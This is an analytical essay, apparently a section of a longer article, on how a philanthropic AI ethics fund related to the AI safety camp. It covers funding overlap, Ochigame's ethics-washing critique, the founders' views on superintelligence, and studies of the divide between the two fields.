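The problem each camp is best known for therefore ended up in the bottom group. The survey's "critical failure" was an accident that killed at least a tenth of humanity, yet respondents rated it less important than value alignment, which the questionnaire illustrated with a machine physically harming someone. Zhang and Dafoe infer that respondents rated the catastrophe lower because it seemed improbable. The differences in importance were small, with all 13 challenges averaging between "somewhat important" and "very important" on a scale from 0 to 3.

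The top concerns were closest to the initiative's work on information quality and surveillance. This only weakly supports its priorities, because the survey followed months of newspaper coverage of Facebook and Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Facebook was also the least trusted organisation in the survey. About half of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers and the US military to develop AI. 41% had that much confidence in technology companies to manage it, and only 26% in the federal government.

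In the longer version of the results, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) also asked about machines that could do almost every economically relevant task better than a typical person. The median respondent saw a 54% chance of such machines by 2028. More respondents expected them to be bad for humanity on balance (34%) than good (26%). The 34% includes the 12% of respondents who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible extinction. The public did not share the view, common among AI ethics researchers at the time, that such machines were too remote to think about.

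Hoffman, one of the initiative's two largest donors, also linked it to AI safety. He had been one of OpenAI's original donors, alongside Musk, in December 2015, a little over a year before he pledged $10 million to the fund. In his 2016 essay, Karnofsky treated OpenAI as part of Musk's effort to reduce the risks of advanced AI.

### Did safety money come from present problems?

*Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (Krakovna, 2018) responded to the complaint that worrying about superintelligence distracts from real problems. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, asked what the two kinds of work might be competing for. Krakovna conceded much of the complaint about press coverage, agreeing that most articles about advanced AI had been alarmist, and would have been "very happy" for the media to drop superintelligence and write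 about existing systems. Krakovna described funding as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". Musk and Open Philanthropy cared specifically about advanced AI and would probably not have funded work that had no bearing on it.

These funders' actions mostly support this. The initiative's one clear grant to a safety-side group went to GovAI and was only about 1% of the initiative's money. Karnofsky had compared AI with Open Philanthropy's other causes, such as immigration policy and macroeconomic policy, and those were the most likely to lose out when AI became a higher priority. Nothing in his essay suggests that AI ethics was ever the next choice for funding.

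One of Krakovna's own examples, however, suggests that the two camps did compete for money. The essay cites the Future of Life Institute's first grants, some of which dealt with the economic and legal effects of AI, as evidence that safety donors were not depriving present problems of funding. The grants are evidence of goodwill between the camps, but they all came from one limited fund, and Open Philanthropy contributed because the fund was too small for all the good proposals. Choosing a project on present-day economics left the panel with less for alignment, and vice versa.

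Donors with interests on both sides also complicate the argument. Nobody can say whether Hoffman would have given more to AI ethics if OpenAI had not existed. Both fields grew, but one could still have grown more slowly because of the other. Krakovna claimed that safety had drawn away a "negligible" number of researchers but gave no figures. The argument is still largely right as a description of private giving between 2015 and 2018, but it does not extend to the competition for researchers, journalists and politicians' time.

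### What the donors fund now

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has kept advanced AI as a priority. Earlier in 2025, it offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals, nearly twice what the initiative granted in five years.

The Future of Life Institute has moved far from the cautious consensus of Asilomar. In 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 100,000 people have signed the statement. The institute has also taken up a present harm that would have suited the initiative well, that of AI companion apps. In March 2026 it announced that Florida's governor had directed state agencies to work with it on the issue. Together they are to produce training for crisis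 counsellors and a form for residents to report harm.

The initiative's donors have gone separate ways. Omidyar Network belongs to Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that in October 2025 pledged $500 million over five years for work on AI and democracy, education, culture, labour and security. The other founding members are the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment. Mozilla had been one of the initiative's grantees. The coalition's pledge amounts to about $100 million a year, more than 20 times the initiative's average, although this again compares a pledge with money granted.

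Neither Knight nor Hoffman was among the ten. Hoffman has funded AI companies as well as charities. In January 2025 he co-founded Manas AI, which uses AI to look for new drugs.

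## How commentators have placed it, and whether the divide holds

Few writers have tried to place the initiative between the two camps, and one of the first articles to describe it treated them as one. *As Concern Grows, Another Philanthropy-Backed AI Watchdog Launches*, published by the news site Inside Philanthropy in January 2017, listed the fund with the Future of Life Institute, Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre, an endowment at Carnegie Mellon and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, a safety group at Berkeley to which Open Philanthropy had given $5.5 million. The article discussed existential threats alongside Facebook's opaque choice of political news, and argued throughout that engineers and technology companies should not make all the decisions about AI.

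The article called the fund the largest of its kind so far. It also called the fund's public-interest mission more credible than that of the Partnership on AI, because the fund's money came from several kinds of donor. A Forbes headline from the same month, *Tech Giants Have Raised $27M To Build More Ethical AI* (2017), credited technology companies, although none of the five donors was one.

By 2022 commentators were no longer comparing the initiative with safety groups. Etulain and colleagues described it, as its leaders had, as a counterweight to industry. Jonathan Zittrain told them that advances in AI would come from "whoever has the data or the most PhDs". They accepted that donors could never match industry's spending, so "counterweight" describes the initiative's purpose better than its achievements. Three years earlier, a former insider had argued that the initiative was on the companies'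 side.

### The case that it served industry

Rodrigo Ochigame worked for 14 months as a graduate researcher in Joichi Ito's AI ethics group at the Media Lab. The argument in The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019) runs roughly as follows:

1. A government can leave a controversial technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that hardly affect profits, or restrict or ban its use.
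2. Companies tend to support the first two and oppose the third. San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville banned facial recognition in 2019, while Microsoft lobbied for milder laws, such as one requiring tests for bias. Big companies may even prefer mild rules to none, because they can more easily afford the staff to comply.
3. Talk of "ethical AI" keeps the debate on the first two options. In 2018 Microsoft, Facebook, Google and IBM all announced principles or fairness tools, and corporate efforts like these often cited research that Ito had supported through the fund.
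4. The fund was close to industry. Most of its money came from technology investors, one of whom, Reid Hoffman, sat on Microsoft's board. Its first director, Tim Hwang, had worked on public policy at Google.
5. When the Media Lab's research conflicted with industry's position, the lab did not break with industry.

Ochigame concludes that "ethical AI" was a lobbying effort that used academics to appear respectable. Critics call this ethics washing, the use of ethical language or research to prevent binding regulation.

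The last premise has the most specific evidence. In November 2018 the Partnership on AI, whose members included the Media Lab, asked academic members to help with a statement on a California bill that would have ended cash bail and expanded the use of pretrial scores. Ochigame and three colleagues objected that the draft treated bias in the scores as a technical fault, when their own research had led them to oppose the scores altogether. They urged Ito to leave the partnership, but the lab remained a member. Ito agreed with much of the complaint, telling a hedge fund billionaire that "they water down stuff we try to say". According to Ochigame, Ito and the partnership's founding co-chair, Mustafa Suleyman, also discussed how promoting AI ethics had become "whitewashing".

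Ochigame also emphasizes that Ito resigned from MIT and several boards in 2019, after the press revealed that he had taken money from Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who had already pleaded guilty to a child prostitution charge. The money went to the Media Lab and Ito's own venture funds, and Ochigame does not claim that any of it reached the AI fund. The scandal is a good reason to doubt Ito's judgment about donors, but it is not evidence that the research served industry. Ito's conflict of interest matters more here, and it existed whatever the research concluded. One of the boards he left was that of the Knight Foundation, a donor to the fund, which had named him as one of the fund's principals while he ran one of the two anchor institutions.

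The fourth premise shows that the fund had connections to industry, but not that industry directed it. Ochigame himself argued for leaving the partnership on the grounds that the fund's money made the lab independent enough to do so. UT Austin's *AI Is Tricky* (2019) quotes Hwang as saying that his time in industry had convinced him of the "great need to bolster voices outside these corporations". He had an obvious interest in saying this, but the grants lend him some support, since they funded all three kinds of work in Ochigame's scheme.

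| Kind of regulation | Grantee's work | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary practice | Oxford Internet Institute's test for bias | Amazon built it into a product |
| Moderate rules | AI Now's method for assessing public algorithms | Canada's government proposed requiring such assessments for federal systems |
| Restriction or ban | ACLU of Massachusetts's campaign against face surveillance | Local bans |

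The third row is hard to reconcile with the claim that the initiative existed to prevent restrictive law. Somerville, one of Ochigame's four examples of a city that chose a ban, is in Massachusetts, where a grantee was using the initiative's money to campaign for such bans. Other grantees publicly fought for legal limits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, helped campaign for a 2020 New York law that requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology they use. It also filed a brief in a case where a court ordered a company to show the defence the code of its DNA analysis software.

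The distribution of funding complicates this defence, because the four advocacy groups together received about 5% of the grant money. Someone who shares Ochigame's suspicions could say that a little campaigning lent credibility to much more research that companies found easy to accept. The initiative's best-documented effect on a company, Amazon's use of the Oxford test, is a voluntary technical adjustment of the kind Ochigame expected industry to welcome.

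Ochigame is persuasive about the Partnership on AI. Access Now, another of the initiative's grantees, resigned from the partnership in 2020 because it had not found that membership changed the attitudes of member companies. This supports Ochigame's view of the partnership and also shows a grantee taking the step that Ito would not. Ochigame's broader claim, that most well-funded work on "ethical AI" suited the technology lobby, rests on examples rather than a count. Ito did not respond to Ochigame's request for comment, and the initiative does not appear to have published a reply. The article has continued to circulate among critics of the field, and *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022) reprinted it in full.

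This dispute took place within the ethics camp. Ochigame and the people Ochigame criticised were all worried about systems already in use, but disagreed over whether to improve or forbid them. Bender and Muldowney (2026) continue the argument in *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, where they call it an "untenable middle ground" to acknowledge the harms of AI products while defending their responsible use.

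The safety camp faces a similar charge. In the AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*, the institute's Sarah Myers West points out that OpenAI asks for regulation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or of models above some threshold, which exempts everything it already sells. If companies can use either camp's vocabulary to avoid binding rules, a funder's closeness to industry is weak evidence of which camp it belongs to.

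### The leaders on superintelligence

Ito (2017) attacked the belief in a "Singularity", a point at which exponentially improving AI overtakes humanity, in *Resisting Reduction*, published in the initiative's first year. He called this belief "a new religion" in Silicon Valley. His main argument was that the start of an exponential curve looks much like the start of an S-curve, which later flattens, and that growth in nature usually flattens. This is a fair warning against extrapolation, but it does not show where the curve will flatten. If AI progress flattened well above human ability, the safety camp's problem would remain.

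Ito rejected the camp's remedy as well as its forecast. His slogan was "Humility over Control", and he wanted people to think of humans and machines as one system, which he called "extended intelligence", instead of seeing machines as rivals. Yet part of the essay is closer to AI safety than he may have intended. In the version on his blog, *Designing our Complex Future with Machines*, he compares corporations that pursue endless financial growth to cancers, and suggests that a corporation is already a kind of superintelligence. Bostrom's paperclip factory was also meant to illustrate a powerful system that pursues one crude measure of success at everyone else's expense.

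Hwang was more dismissive, telling UT Austin in 2019, after he had left the initiative, that AI is "not going to climb out of your computer and destroy you". He thought the real threats were negligence and incompetence, and that people who worked with machine learning were humble about it because it broke so often. He was talking about much weaker systems than today's. Rejecting the Terminator scenario does not separate the camps either, since Max Tegmark had made the same complaint about the films. Hwang also suspected that deepfakes "may be a distraction", although the initiative had paid for software to detect them, so people in AI ethics were also calling present harms a distraction.

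Zittrain's concerns are harder to classify. In the Berkman Klein Center's *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019), he shared critics' concerns about bias, mistakes and misuse, but added that we should also worry about "what will happen when A.I. gets it right". He feared people would come to rely on answers nobody could explain, which he called intellectual debt. In The Harvard Crimson's *Fifteen Questions* (2023), he compared AI to asbestos, a useful material that builders put everywhere. He had long championed technologies that anyone could build on, but not ones that would help someone build a nuclear reactor in their backyard. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Harvard Law Professor Explains the AI Battle Between Tech and Government* (2026), he predicted that companies would resist liability for what their models produce by saying they could no longer afford to run them.

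The three men were speaking for themselves and did not all hold the same view. Ito and Hwang both treated a machine takeover as a fantasy. Zittrain took large-scale harm seriously but did not focus on loss of control. Their views help explain why so little of the money went to safety research, but the grant to GovAI shows that such research was not ruled out.

### Attempts at reconciliation

While the initiative was making its grants, other researchers were arguing that the camps belonged together. In 2017 Seth Baum, who directs a research institute on global catastrophes, proposed dividing people instead into those who want AI to benefit society and those who pursue it mainly for its intellectual interest. On that view the two camps are natural allies, since both want to change researchers' norms and make any AI system, present or future, more beneficial. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó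 hÉigeartaigh argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that splitting the subject into near and long term was a mistake. Cave ran the Leverhulme Centre, one of the initiative's grantees.

A later paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), proposes that the harms themselves are connected, because existing AI systems can raise the risk of a catastrophe that has some other immediate cause. For example, a society whose information systems have broken down may handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly. If this is right, the initiative's grants on disinformation should have interested safety funders too. But the paper describes mechanisms without estimating their size. A funder who cares mostly about extinction would need that estimate before choosing a fact-checking project over alignment research.

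The best-known quarrel between the camps came after these proposals. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. More than 30,000 people signed. Prominent researchers in AI ethics objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and neglected the harm that companies were already doing. Roytburg and Miller, however, cite the broad support for a moratorium as evidence of common ground. Both readings are reasonable, because the critics also wanted to restrain the companies and disagreed mainly about the reasons.

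Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, use the quarrel to argue that the two camps are largely stereotypes. They find that both sides distrust technology companies, want stronger regulation and support many of the same policies. They also say neither label fits many others, including security professionals, open-source developers and most people outside rich countries. Someone's view on extinction risk need not determine their view on open models or on whether AI companies threaten democracy.

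They accept that the differences are real, and they think the deepest is over how likely AI is to escape human control. Safety researchers tend to consider this a serious prospect, while ethics researchers tend to consider it negligible for the foreseeable future. Many of the quarrels about money and urgency follow from this disagreement. The camps also differ in their moral priorities, as Prunkl and Whittlestone had suggested. Better evidence could narrow the disagreement about control but would not settle the one about moral priorities.

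Bristow and colleagues also left their commentators unnamed and withheld some references because the topic was sensitive. Evidently the camps were real enough that people worried about what others in the field would think.

### Measuring the separation

Two groups can hold a wide range of opinions and still seldom work together, so studies of co-authorship test something different from studies of opinion. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers. Of the remaining papers, only 609 (9.5%) contained terms from both lists. They then mapped collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

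Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were within a camp, well above the roughly 50% expected if authors chose partners without regard to camp. The links between the camps also depend on few people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the within-camp share rose to 90.7%. About 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the camps.

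The same data give a strong reason for caution, because the study classified 2,328 of its 4,564 authors (51%) as "mixed", meaning that their work used both safety and ethics terms. The published percentages fit together exactly if every collaboration joins two safety researchers, two ethics researchers or one of each, so the calculation seems either to leave out the mixed authors or to assign each of them to a side. Either way, the headline figure does not show this middle group, which is about half the field. The study is good evidence of separate networks but much weaker evidence of a feud, because researchers in neighbouring specialties often publish separately without any hostility, and the study includes no such pair for comparison.

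Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in 2025, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then asked about their concerns. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern. Kate Crawford's 2016 complaint that such talk was "a distraction" therefore looks wrong as a claim about ordinary readers.

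But her complaint was also about researchers and institutions, which the experiments do not cover. Someone reading a headline does not have to choose between concerns, but a funder with a fixed budget or a legislature with limited time does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that discusses the experiments, likewise concludes that they are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open its effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Viktoriya Krakovna's claim that the camps did not compete for money needs a different test, such as tracking what particular donors and agencies gave up when they took on AI safety.

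### Different lines of division

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decisions, accepts that long-term risks are serious but doubts that the camps can be reconciled on current terms. In the 2025 position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp criticize longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. On this view, if the future could hold 10 quadrillion people, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth 10 billion lives, more than everyone now alive, and would outweigh any present injustice. They argue that the two perspectives are "structurally at odds" because longtermism is built to override concern for present harms. They add that the probabilities in such calculations are personal judgments, and that rights violations should not be part of the calculation.

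This is a strong objection to one argument for AI safety, but the field does not depend on that argument. Holden Karnofsky's 2016 case looked only about 20 years ahead, and someone who gives no weight to distant generations could still want to prevent a catastrophe that would kill people already alive. Müller and Spielkamp also describe a path from human rights violations to weaker democracy, then to failures of cooperation, and finally to a society unable to deal with existential threats. This is close to the reconcilers' argument, and as they acknowledge, it needs evidence too. Their complaint about resources is easier to check. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety, about 14 times the total the initiative gave away.

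Some recent writers disagree sharply about the future but still agree on policy. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, rejects the picture of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. "AI 2027" is a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and co-authors set out measures that suit both outlooks, including transparency from developers, independent audits and a ban on AI running critical systems by itself. The initiative's researchers had asked for something like this transparency and auditing for pretrial scores.

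In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) replace the usual line between the camps with two axes, which measure how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as the time organisations need to change. Many AI executives rank high on the first and low on the second because they expect superintelligence to overcome the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both seriously. They regard alignment as only one of many defences, and society's resilience as the most neglected.

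The initiative would rank high on the second axis, because such bottlenecks occur in courts, newsrooms and city purchasing offices. It is harder to place on the first, because its founders expected AI to affect nearly everyone, but Ito and Hwang doubted AI would ever become the kind of power the safety camp feared.
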